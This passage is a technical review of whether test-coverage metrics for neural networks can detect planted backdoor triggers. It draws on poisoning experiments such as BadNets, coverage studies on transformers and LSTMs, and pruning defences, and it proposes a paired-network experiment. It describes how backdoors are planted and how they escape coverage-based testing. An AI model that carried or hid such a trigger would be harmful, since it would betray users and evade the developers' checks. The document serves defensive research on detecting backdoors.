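Yuan and colleagues knew about this problem, so they update the score only when a test raises it. But the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 follow. If +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100, and the tool ignores the other two tests. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling ordinary test sets 20 times for each of the same six image classifiers. The lowest NLC score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet.

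In the payment example, the four original tests give the hidden layer an NLC of 0.139. Adding the input that the network wrongly approves, which has an invoice and a contract but no signature, lowers the score to 0.133. A tool that keeps only inputs that raise NLC would discard the one test that exposes the wrong rule. A new test lowers a neuron's variance if the neuron's activation on that test is within about one standard deviation of the mean, so a hidden trigger that works through ordinary activations may well reduce the score.

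NLC also has no upper limit. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the same CIFAR-10 test images added 0.61 to one network's score and 403.95 to another's, and nobody can say what share of either network these increases represent. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to push the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues reply that developers then cannot tell when to stop testing. The high-coverage inference doesn't work with such a measure, because no score can show that the tests have exercised nearly everything.

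The way NLC combines its numbers has two further problems. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the score, so anything unusual in the earlier layers would barely change it. Adding up covariances also hides which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two examples with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third. In the other, only the first and third vary together, but twice as strongly. The sum is 16 in both cases.

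They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which is 56 for the first example and 48 for the second. They admit that this would take longer to compute and leave the other problems unsolved. The determinant would also be zero whenever even one neuron in the layer never changed its activation, which makes it awkward for networks with idle neurons.

Kim and colleagues also question whether the noisy suites were less varied than the original test set. They measured how closely each suite's overall distribution of activations matched that of the full CIFAR-10 test set. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images came almost 200 times closer than noisy copies of 100 similar images. The expected order therefore depends on how one measures variety, which makes NLC's success at reproducing that order less impressive. The result doesn't show that the noisy copies were as varied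 as the original test set, because an average over all activations can miss many differences between images.

### Criteria that follow a decision

A different team proposed neuron path coverage in 2022 to capture a network's decision logic. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the method first identifies the neurons in each layer that contributed most to the answer. These neurons form a path through the network, comparable to the route an input takes through the branches of a program. The method then measures distances between paths and turns them into a score much as surprise coverage does.

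This method seems closer to what a tester looking for a backdoor would want. A clean picture of a cat and a triggered picture of a dog might both get the label "cat", but through different neurons. However, the method finds paths only for inputs that the tester has run, so a clean test suite still doesn't reveal the path that a trigger would take. It also needs access to the weights, and the technique for finding the important neurons doesn't work for models that generate text or images.

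Causal coverage, introduced in 2023, measures connections between neurons instead of paths. It is the share of connections whose two neurons have statistically dependent activations on the test suite, after correcting for the influence of other neurons. Unlike neuron path coverage, it has since been tested on language models.

### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, applied NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, causal coverage and two versions of NLC to transformers. One of these versions, NLC+, excludes tests that would lower the score. The models were encoder-only models such as BERT, which process a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as Llama, which generate text piece by piece, and T5, which combines the two designs. They had between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. The six tasks were translation, summarisation and four classification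 tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news article.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of both parts as neurons, along with the combined output of the attention heads and the intermediate layer of the feed-forward part. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which the attention part uses to weight and combine information from different tokens.

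With the usual layer widths, this definition gives BERT about 65,000 neurons and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model about 745,000. For simple criteria such as NC, computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. NLC stores a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, which comes to about 5.5 billion numbers for the Llama model, compared with its 7 billion weights. Ren and colleagues left out sign-sign coverage (SS) because of the computation it requires. It compares tests in pairs, and a suite of 5,000 tests has about 12.5 million pairs. They also ruled out criteria that require combinations of neuron states, because the computation grows exponentially with the size of the combination.

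Each neuron has a separate activation for every token, so a tester must choose how to combine them into one value. Ren and colleagues average them over the whole text. This can hide a short trigger, just as averaging a feature map can hide a small patch, although attention may carry the trigger's effect to other tokens.

Counting each neuron separately at every position would avoid the averaging, but BERT would then have more than eight million units for a 128-token text. The same trigger would also affect different units depending on its position in the text. Ren and colleagues suggest looking for a smaller selection of tokens or layers that is informative enough, but do not say which to choose.

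### Errors and harmless changes

Ren and colleagues first tested whether coverage rises more when a test suite contains inputs that the model misclassifies. They took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. Small changes to letters or words left the model's answer the same in the noise version but made it wrong in the adversarial version. In one example, replacing "How" with "Htow" has no effect, while replacing "medicine" with "medicwne" changes the answer. They then added each set separately to the original texts, making two suites of equal size.

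The table shows how many percentage points each set added to the coverage of the original texts.

| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise / errors | Encoder-only: noise / errors | Encoder-decoder: noise / errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
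| Causal coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Errors usually add slightly more coverage than noise. Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32% in their summary and 0.28% in their detailed results, but the 33 pairs of figures they print give an average of about 0.23 percentage points. With any of these averages, nearly all of the increase comes from the texts being new. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 cases, so it is probably real for some criteria, but it is too small to help a tester.

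NLC did no better than the older criteria. Its value fell in all three kinds of model, whether the added texts contained errors or only noise. In two of the three, texts with only noise raised NLC+ more than texts with errors did.

None of the models had a planted trigger, but the experiment shows why a rise in coverage would be weak evidence of one. A trigger phrase may well raise SNAC because it is unusual, but a harmless typing error raises it too, and a trigger made of common words might raise it very little. These criteria mainly detect that an input is new in some way, so a tester can't tell from a higher score whether the model's behaviour has changed.

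Another difficulty is that unaltered test texts already scored between 45% and 50% on the boundary criteria, NBC and SNAC, in the classification tasks. The image networks that Usman and colleagues tested scored below 7%. The data used to set each neuron's normal range may have been too limited. Ren and colleagues say that testers still choose this data largely by trial and error, and that running a language model on all its training data would take too much computation. If almost half the neurons exceed their recorded maximum on ordinary text, a neuron that does so is weak evidence of a trigger.

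### Variety in a test suite

Coverage reflected the variety of a test suite more reliably. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with suites made by repeatedly altering a small subset of them, as Yuan and colleagues had done with images. Ren's team expected coverage to be highest for the original texts, followed by a large suite of altered copies and then a smaller one. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations for the classification tasks and 18 of 22 for the generation tasks, where each configuration combined a model, a criterion and its setting.

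NBC, SNAC and causal coverage gave the expected order every time, while NLC and NLC+ together did so in only 4 of 10 configurations. Yuan and colleagues found almost the reverse for image classifiers, where NLC succeeded and NBC and SNAC failed. The alterations may explain the difference, since random noise on every pixel could push many more neurons out of their range than a changed word does. A criterion that ranks test suites well for one kind of network may not do so for another. Kim and colleagues' objection about the expected order also applies here.

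For the second check, Ren and colleagues varied the balance between classes. They compared test suites of 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts drawn equally from two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Because the last two suites are the same size, the difference in coverage between them must come from something other than the number of tests.

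These results are useful for comparing two suites, but they don't make a high score meaningful on its own. On the Llama model, 2,500 texts from a single class gave a KMNC of 95.2% with k = 10, and the balanced suite gave 98.9%. With a threshold of 0.25, NC was 95.8% for the single-class suite and 96.6% for the balanced one. Leaving out a class barely changes the score, as with the digit classifiers that reached high coverage on images of 0 alone. A trigger absent from the tests would be even harder to notice from the score.

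### Using coverage to find errors in language models

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a program that generated new texts. Starting from 1,000 texts, the program replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words until it had produced 10,000 new texts. It kept the new texts that raised coverage and changed them further. The table shows how many of the 10,000 the models got wrong in the classification tasks, and how long the coverage measurements took.

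| Guidance | Texts that caused errors | Time for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,589 | – |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

NC made almost no difference. With all three criteria, the share of texts that caused errors rose from 15.89% to 20.45%. In translation and summarisation, the same combination lowered BLEU, which scores output quality by overlap with reference texts, by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes. Measuring coverage for these tasks took more than two hours.

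This is better evidence for coverage than the first experiment, because even a weak signal can help a program that uses it repeatedly. But the program searched for errors that small changes to ordinary text can cause. Such errors are common, since random changes alone found nearly 1,600. A backdoor may respond to only one phrase, which a program that swaps in synonyms is unlikely to produce, for the same reason that DeepHunter is unlikely to draw a white square.

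Coverage-guided generation assumes that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes errors more likely to appear. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) identify this assumption in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers that covers work up to April 2025. They still list the correlation between structural coverage and testing goals as an open challenge, along with whether the methods carry over to other tasks and models.

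## Coverage measured on a network with a planted trigger

Usman and colleagues poisoned a digit classifier and measured coverage on it to see directly how coverage responds to a trigger. They say earlier evaluations had not done this.

### The poisoning experiment

The BadNets attack planted the trigger by adding a small white square to the bottom right corner of 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. A small convolutional network trained on the altered set learned to answer "7" when the square appears. It classified 98.63% of the clean test images correctly, but only 10.38% of the test images with the square. About 10.3% of MNIST test images are sevens, so the network seems to have answered "7" nearly every time the square was present.

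To measure coverage, the team drew a suite of 1,000 clean test images at random. They made six more suites by replacing 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of these images with triggered ones. All the suites were the same size, so suite size could not explain any difference in coverage. The team measured coverage under 14 criterion settings and averaged the results over five runs.

| Coverage as triggered images replaced clean ones | Criterion settings |
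|---|---|
| rose | KMNC (k = 10 and k = 1000), TKNC (k = 1000), NBC, SNAC |
| stayed at 100% | NC (threshold 0), VV |
| stayed at 0% | SS |
| hardly changed | NC (thresholds 0.2 and 0.75) |
| fell | NC (threshold 0.5), TKNC (k = 10), SV, VS |

The most important result is that the suite with no triggered images already reached 100% on both neuron coverage at threshold 0 and the VV variant of neural MC/DC. A tester who relied on either criterion would have met every obligation and seen an accuracy of 98.52% without ever testing the backdoor. This is a counterexample, in a trained network, to the inference that high coverage rules out a hidden trigger. The payment network was also a counterexample, but it was constructed rather than trained.

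Requiring more tests per obligation would not have helped with VV. The tool counts how often a suite meets each obligation, and about 13,000 pairs of clean images met even the least covered one. However, the team applied neural MC/DC to whole feature maps. Applying it to individual neurons would create many more obligations, and the clean suite might not have met them all.

Usman and colleagues suggest that developers can shrink a test set if a smaller one reaches the same coverage. With NC at threshold 0 or VV, a developer following this advice could remove every triggered image from the test set without changing the coverage score.

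### How much coverage rose

The five settings in which coverage rose look more promising, but the published graph does not show the size of the increases. Usman and colleagues normalised each criterion's results, dividing the change from the clean suite by the difference between the largest and smallest changes. A steady rise from 60.0% to 60.1% would therefore reach the same normalised value as a steady rise from 60% to 90%.

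One of the five, TKNC with k = 1000, is hard to interpret because the tool's figures for this setting on other networks contradict TKNC's definition. For the boundary criteria, the number of times tests met each obligation gives some idea of the size of the effect.

Some of these counts are wrong. Counts for criteria that use single images never exceed 255, although each suite has 1,000 images. The highest count for NC at threshold 0 is about 232, the remainder when 1,000 is divided by 256, so the counters apparently restart at zero after 255. The error should not affect NBC and SNAC, whose counts are small.

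In the clean suite, no neuron exceeded its training maximum on more than about one image. In the suite with 100 triggered images, one neuron did so on about 65, so the trigger clearly affected at least one neuron. But the average neuron exceeded its maximum on only 0.07 images, which means SNAC cannot have been higher than about 7%. A tester who saw only this score would probably think it was an ordinary low score.

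In a parallel experiment with adversarial examples, on a network with the same types of layers, Usman and colleagues replaced 10% of a clean suite with images strongly altered by FGSM. The average neuron exceeded its maximum on 0.68 images, about ten times as many as with the trigger. Coverage rose under ten of the 14 settings, compared with five for the trigger, so a criterion that responds to adversarial examples may miss triggers.

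The team most likely set the neurons' ranges on clean images. If the ranges had also covered 600 poisoned images, it is unlikely that about 65 of the 100 triggered images would have exceeded the highest activation. A tester who has only the poisoned training set would therefore probably get a weaker signal.

### Accuracy on the same suites

Accuracy against the original labels responded much more clearly.

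| Triggered images in the suite of 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.52% |
| 10 | 97.70% |
| 20 | 96.74% |
| 30 | 95.76% |
| 50 | 93.96% |
| 70 | 92.32% |
| 100 | 89.60% |

A tester might overlook the first drop, which is less than one percentage point. But anyone who looked at the errors would find images with a white square in the same corner, all classified as sevens. A tester who has labelled triggered images can therefore find this backdoor without measuring coverage.

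Coverage could still be useful if triggered images arrive without labels, for example while the network is in use. A sudden rise in SNAC might then justify a closer look. But harmless changes can raise SNAC too, as Ren and colleagues found with typing errors in language models. MNIST digits have black corners, so a white square in one corner might raise SNAC even in a clean network. Usman and colleagues do not report showing the same triggered images to a clean network, which would test this.

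The experiment is also small, covering one poisoned network with one visible trigger in a fixed place and one target label. The article shows triggered CIFAR-10 photographs that a second poisoned network labels "horse", but it reports coverage only for MNIST. The researchers put the triggers into the test suites themselves, so the results don't show whether a tester could have found the square.

### A clean and a backdoored network side by side

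In *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared a backdoored network with a normally trained one. Both were LSTMs, which read their input in steps and carry a memory from one step to the next. These read each MNIST image row by row. With the trigger present, the backdoored network gave the planted label every time and the clean one gave it 9.5% of the time, about what chance would give with ten digits.

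The team designed three criteria for networks of this type:

- Boundary coverage (BC) counts the steps at which the network keeps an unusually large share of its memory.
- Step-wise coverage (SC) counts the steps at which the short-term memory changes sharply.
- Temporal coverage (TC) divides the curve of the short-term memory into five segments and labels each low, medium or high. This gives 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns, and TC is the share that the tests produce.

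The table below shows coverage for three digits. Each cell gives the percentage for the training images alone, then with clean test images added, then with triggered test images added.

| Network | Digit | BC | SC | TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0 | 39 / 39 / 39 | 25 / 25 / 25 | 16 / 17 / 17 |
| clean | 6 | 29 / 29 / 29 | 18 / 18 / 18 | 30 / 30 / 30 |
| clean | 9 | 32 / 32 / 32 | 29 / 29 / 29 | 22 / 22 / 22 |
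| backdoored | 0 | 39 / 39 / 39 | 18 / 18 / 25 | 30 / 30 / 33 |
| backdoored | 6 | 25 / 25 / 25 | 18 / 18 / 21 | 60 / 60 / 63 |
| backdoored | 9 | 7 / 7 / 7 | 18 / 18 / 21 | 27 / 27 / 29 |

On the clean network, triggered images added no more coverage than clean ones. On the backdoored network, clean images added no coverage, while triggered images raised SC and TC for all three digits. The changed pixels alone therefore do not explain the rise, at least for this pair of networks. This is the best available evidence that a backdoor itself can affect coverage.

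The increases in SC are small, though, and BC did not change. The SC figures are consistent with a total of 28 obligations, one for each row of the image, so the increases amount to two newly covered rows for the digit 0 and one each for 6 and 9.

The two networks also differed before anyone added a triggered image. For the digit 6, TC on the training images was 30% on the clean network and 60% on the backdoored one, a difference ten times as large as the rise the trigger caused. For the digit 9, BC was 32% on the clean network and 7% on the backdoored one. Comparing only one network of each kind can't show whether the backdoor caused these differences, because two clean networks trained from different random starting weights might differ as much.

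Huang and colleagues conclude only that their criteria are sensitive to triggered inputs on an attacked model. They say more accurate detection would need finer criteria, such as ones that use knowledge of the backdoor. They did not report NC or the other neuron-level criteria for this pair, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Usman and colleagues.

Causal coverage has also been evaluated on backdoor inputs. *DL_CC*, ZhenlanJi's code repository for the criterion, lists them among the inputs used and includes a picture of the coverage they produced on CIFAR-10. The researchers already had the trigger in that evaluation too. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures structural coverage on a backdoored network, and none from any year that compares many clean and backdoored networks on the same clean tests.

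### An experiment with many twins

Such a comparison would not be difficult for small image classifiers. The first part would test whether coverage on clean tests differs between clean and backdoored networks:

1. Researchers train several hundred pairs of networks. The two networks in a pair have the same architecture, starting weights and training images, except that an attacker has poisoned a small share of the images for one of them.
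2. They vary the trigger, the target label and the share of poisoned images from pair to pair, and check that each backdoor works and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.
3. They run one fixed suite of clean images through every network. They choose the criteria, thresholds and data for the neurons' ranges in advance and use them for all networks.
4. They compare the coverage scores of the two groups.

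Using many pairs would show how much coverage varies between clean networks, which the experiment with two LSTMs could not show. A third group of networks would be useful, trained on images that contain the trigger but have their correct labels. If its scores matched those of the backdoored group, coverage would be responding to the unusual training images rather than to the planted behaviour.

In the second part, the researchers would run a coverage-guided generator on each backdoored network, without any information about the trigger, and count how often it produces an input that activates the backdoor. They would also run a generator that alters images at random for the same number of attempts, so that any advantage of the coverage-guided generator could be attributed to coverage.

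This control matters because higher coverage may bring only a few more failures. On a digit network without a planted backdoor, Huang and colleagues generated 10,000 tests at random and another 10,000 guided by their criteria. Guidance raised BC from 57% to 100% and SC from 52% to 100%, but the number of adversarial examples rose only from 226 to 244. The guided examples came from 32 original images instead of 18, and this variety may matter more than the total when testing for a hidden trigger.

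The generator would also have to be able to keep a triggered image. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepConcolic, a tool that rejects new inputs too far from a known one. One of its two distance measures is the largest change to any pixel. Turning a black pixel white is the largest change possible, so under this measure the tool would reject a white square in a black corner at any meaningful limit. The other measure counts the changed pixels, so a small square could pass.

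The researchers would then have to distinguish triggers from ordinary adversarial examples, since either can cause a wrong label. They could copy the suspicious change onto many other clean images and run these through both the backdoored network and its clean twin. A working trigger should make the backdoored network, but not the twin, assign the target label to most of them.

There is some evidence that a search can find something close to a trigger, although coverage does not guide that search. *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts from a clean image or random noise and identifies the neurons with the most influence on the network's output. It then changes the input to increase that influence and derives a candidate trigger from the result. If more than half of the inputs with candidate triggers get the same label, the method reports a backdoor.

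In a case study on small digit classifiers, most labels produced during the search became the planted label on the two backdoored networks, while the labels on a clean network stayed fairly evenly spread. In a related test with five kinds of attack, the search found influential neurons that increasingly matched those the real trigger used. The overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either group, levelled off at about 0.6 after 35 rounds.

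Jin and colleagues' method has an advantage over a coverage-guided generator because it searches for inputs that strongly affect the network's answer. A coverage score increases whenever a test reaches a new neuron or range, whether or not that neuron or range influences the answer. Jin and colleagues also assume that the network has a single trigger with a single target label. A fair experiment would compare their method with the random and coverage-guided generators, to show whether a failure to find the trigger is due to coverage or to the difficulty of the search.

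### From a coverage score to a probability

The first part of the experiment would give two numbers for any chosen score: how often clean networks reach it and how often backdoored ones do. Their ratio, called the likelihood ratio, tells a tester how much to change the probability that a network has a backdoor:

likelihood ratio = P(high score | backdoor) / P(high score | no backdoor)

odds of a backdoor after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

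In a hypothetical example, 80% of clean networks and 76% of backdoored ones reach 95% coverage on the clean suite. The likelihood ratio is 0.76/0.80 = 0.95. If a tester thinks beforehand that 1% of such networks have a backdoor, the odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 0.95 gives odds of 0.0096, so a network that reaches 95% coverage has about a 0.95% probability of having a backdoor.

The same calculation works with whole networks. Of 10,000 networks, 100 have a backdoor and 9,900 do not. If 76 of the backdoored networks and 7,920 of the clean ones score high, then 76 of the 7,996 high scorers have a backdoor, which is again about 0.95%. That is close to the 1% rate among all the networks, so the tester learns almost nothing from a high score.

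The next table shows how the result would change with other hypothetical ratios, starting each time from 1%.

| Likelihood ratio of a high score | Probability of a backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 1.00% |
| 0.95 | 0.95% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 0.10% |

A high coverage score is strong evidence against a backdoor only if backdoored networks rarely reach it. If they reach it a tenth as often as clean networks, for example, then only 8% of them reach a score that 80% of clean networks reach. A backdoor might also make neurons more active on clean images, so that backdoored networks reach high scores more often than clean ones. A high score would then make a backdoor slightly more likely.

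No published experiment has measured the ratio for any criterion, but for NC at threshold 0 it is probably close to 1. Usman and colleagues' poisoned network reached 100% on clean images. Another network with the same types of layers, which they tested only on clean digits, also reached 100%. If nearly all small classifiers reach 100%, the score can't separate backdoored ones from clean ones.

A few hundred pairs would be enough to tell a useless criterion from a useful one. Even with 100 networks of each kind, observed shares of 76% and 80% would give a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 0.82 to 1.10. That interval would be too wide to distinguish 0.95 from 1, but it would rule out 0.5.

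A tester who measures several criteria can't simply multiply their ratios, because NC, KMNC and SNAC all come from the same activations and their scores partly repeat the same information. If each of the 14 settings had a ratio of 0.95, multiplying them would give 0.49 and seem to halve the probability of a backdoor. Multiplying is justified only if the scores are independent among clean networks and also among backdoored ones. The experiment with many twins could avoid the problem by treating the whole set of scores as one result and measuring how often it occurs in each group.

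## Which neurons a trigger uses, and defences built on that

The idle-structure inference depends on which neurons stayed idle on clean inputs, and a coverage score omits this because it reduces all of a network's activations to a single number. The inference works only if triggers activate those idle neurons and few other neurons are idle. Experiments since 2017 support the first condition in some networks and contradict it in others. The second condition is a bigger problem, because ordinary networks often have many idle neurons that no trigger uses.

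### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) looked inside the networks they had poisoned, the first of which was an MNIST classifier. Its trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network answer with the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4. The network got 0.48% of clean test images wrong, compared with 0.50% for a normally trained one, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the attack. But some filters in the first layer seemed to recognise only the trigger.

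Their second network classified American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Gu and colleagues found no such filters in this network's first layer. They think this is partly because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its trigger detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, they compared each neuron's average activation on clean and triggered images. Three groups of neurons responded only when the sticker was present, while the other neurons behaved much the same with or without it.

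A neuron can respond to a trigger without influencing the network's answer, but a further experiment suggests that these groups did influence it. The team multiplied the weights leading into the groups by a constant factor, then retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish traffic signs, as a user might after downloading the network.

| Factor | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
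|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

A Swedish network built from a clean American one scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones. In the backdoored networks, the gap between clean and triggered signs grew from 13 to 29 percentage points as the factor rose from 1 to 100, so these neurons evidently produced much of the backdoor's effect.

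The fall in clean accuracy is harder to explain if the neurons respond only to the trigger. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its weighted inputs add up to a negative number, and multiplying the weights by 100 makes that sum more negative, so the output stays at zero. Some clean Swedish signs therefore probably activated at least some of these neurons. The claim that they are active only with the trigger rests on averages over many images, which can hide an occasional weak response.

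### Removing the least active neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this observation into a defence. They reason that a network which learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity, and that the backdoor occupies neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. A defender can remove those neurons without knowing the trigger:

1. Run clean validation inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A whole feature map counts as one neuron.
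2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on the clean inputs again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy falls below a limit set in advance.

They work on the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect.

The removal goes through roughly three phases. The defender first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which has no effect. The defender then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate falls sharply while clean accuracy barely changes. Finally, the defender starts removing neurons that respond to clean inputs, and stops when accuracy drops.

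Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three backdoored networks. In the face network, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify anyone wearing them as one chosen person. In the speech network, a noise pattern made the network label each spoken digit as the next one up. In the traffic-sign network, a Post-it note caused a wrong answer, but not a particular one. The table shows the attack success rate when pruning stopped after a 4% loss of clean accuracy, and the effect of fine-tuning, which here means a little further training on clean data.

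| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher starting rates: 100% for faces and 99% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign figures after defence look worse partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

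Fine-tuning provides a second check on whether the backdoor neurons are dormant. Training changes the weights leading into a ReLU neuron only if some training input activates it, so fine-tuning on clean data should leave a dormant backdoor neuron unchanged. Fine-tuning barely weakened the attack on traffic signs, but it completely removed the backdoor on faces. Some of the neurons behind the face backdoor may have responded weakly to clean faces, or changes elsewhere in the network may have cancelled their effect.

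The pruning results support the first condition of the idle-structure inference, at least for these three networks, but they also show that the second can fail badly. Pruning hardly affected the backdoor until the team had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, when the attack success rate fell sharply. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, which have 256 feature maps in that layer, this would be roughly 174 to 210 of them. A tester who flagged every quiet neuron in such a layer would have flagged mostly neurons that the trigger did not need.

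Clean networks have idle neurons too. Engineers pruning ordinary networks to make them run faster had already found that they could remove a significant fraction of the neurons without losing accuracy. The aircraft network that Usman and colleagues tested left about a third of its neurons inactive on every test image. Finding idle neurons therefore doesn't tell a tester whether a network has a backdoor.

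Pruning also doesn't show whether a network had a backdoor. A defender without the trigger can see only how clean accuracy changes, and it can stay flat and then fall whether or not there was a backdoor. Pruning may still make the network safer. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects this defence can make clean and triggered behaviour use the same neurons.

### How dormant neurons fit with full coverage

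The poisoned digit network that Usman and colleagues tested reached 100% neuron coverage (NC) on clean images at a threshold of 0. Every neuron the tool counted was therefore active on at least one clean image, which seems to rule out dormant neurons that only the trigger activates.

The two findings are compatible because NC counts a neuron as covered after a single activation above the threshold, while the pruning defence averages each neuron's activation over many inputs and applies to only one layer. A constructed example has four neurons in the last convolutional layer and 1,000 clean images.

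| Neuron | Average on clean images | Highest on any clean image | Average on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |
| F | 0.001 | 0.4 | 6 |
| G | 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| H | 2.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

All four neurons exceed zero at least once, so NC is 100% at a threshold of 0. The pruning defence would still remove E first and F second, and removing F would disable the backdoor.

Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers NC to 50% and leaves E and F uncovered. The clean data gives no way to tell the harmless neuron E from the backdoor neuron F. If anything, F looks slightly more normal because its average is higher. Only the last column shows the difference, and a tester can't fill in that column without the trigger.

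The example also fits the boundary measurements from the same poisoned network. When Usman and colleagues added 100 triggered images, one neuron exceeded its training maximum on about 65 of them, as F would here. But the dormant neurons and the full coverage come from different networks, so the example shows only that both findings could be true of one network.

Averaging the values within a feature map can hide a small trigger too. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) compared three ways of summarising a map: the sum of its absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), the square root of the sum of their squares (ℓ2), and the largest absolute value (ℓ∞). They found that backdoors stand out most clearly in the largest absolute value.

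For example, in a map with 64 positions, a clean image might produce 0.5 everywhere, while a trigger might produce 6 in one position and 0 in the others.

| Measure | Clean image | Triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (ℓ1) | 32 | 6 |
| Root of the sum of squares (ℓ2) | 4 | 6 |
| Largest value (ℓ∞) | 0.5 | 6 |

When the trigger is present, the neuron seems less active if measured by the sum but twelve times as active if measured by the largest value. Cheng and colleagues therefore use the largest value to choose which neurons to prune, and report that this lowers the attack success rate while keeping accuracy on clean images high. A tester looking for idle neurons also has to choose between these measures, and the choice can affect which neurons look suspicious.

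### Where the inference fails

The pruning experiments all used convolutional networks. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried the defence on a fully connected network with five layers of 512 neurons, which classified records of internet traffic as normal or as an attack. The backdoor made the network accept an attack as normal if one packet had a slightly different time-to-live value, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. The backdoor worked at least 99.8% of the time on both datasets.

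Pruning did not remove this backdoor in any of Bachl and colleagues' tests. They ranked neurons by average activation and pruned all layers, only the last layer or only the first, then tried ranking neurons by how often they were active. They also checked whether dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, or the small number of attacks in the data explained the failure. Accuracy on ordinary traffic fell when they removed too many neurons.

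To find out why, they measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. If the network had separate backdoor neurons, their correlations should be close to 1 and those of the other neurons close to 0, and pruning should remove the highly correlated neurons first. Instead, many correlations lay in between, and the neurons pruned early did not have especially high ones. They concluded that most neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary traffic.

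The correlation and the failure of pruning are together good evidence that this backdoor did not depend on a separate group of quiet neurons. The correlation alone can't prove this, because a neuron can respond to the trigger without affecting the answer. The overlap arose from ordinary poisoning, with no special effort to hide the backdoor from pruning.

Fine-tuning didn't help much either, and it took more computation than training a new network from scratch. Removing some first-layer neurons before fine-tuning did noticeably weaken the backdoor, mainly on one dataset. The team suspects that the first layer mattered because the trigger was so simple, and doubts that the method would work in general.

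The same team had more success with random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. Each tree puts an input through a series of tests that lead to a leaf containing the tree's answer. Removing the leaves that clean data used least cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero on one dataset. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed. A leaf handles only the inputs that reach it, so it resembles a line of code more closely than a neuron does. Christiano and colleagues' theorem on decision trees relies on the same property.

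On the second dataset, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time after pruning. That dataset had 965 traffic records with varying time-to-live values and no planted trigger, compared with seven in the first. Clean data therefore used some of the same leaves as the backdoor. Even in a model made of separate branches, unused parts are a reliable guide to a backdoor only if ordinary inputs don't resemble the trigger.

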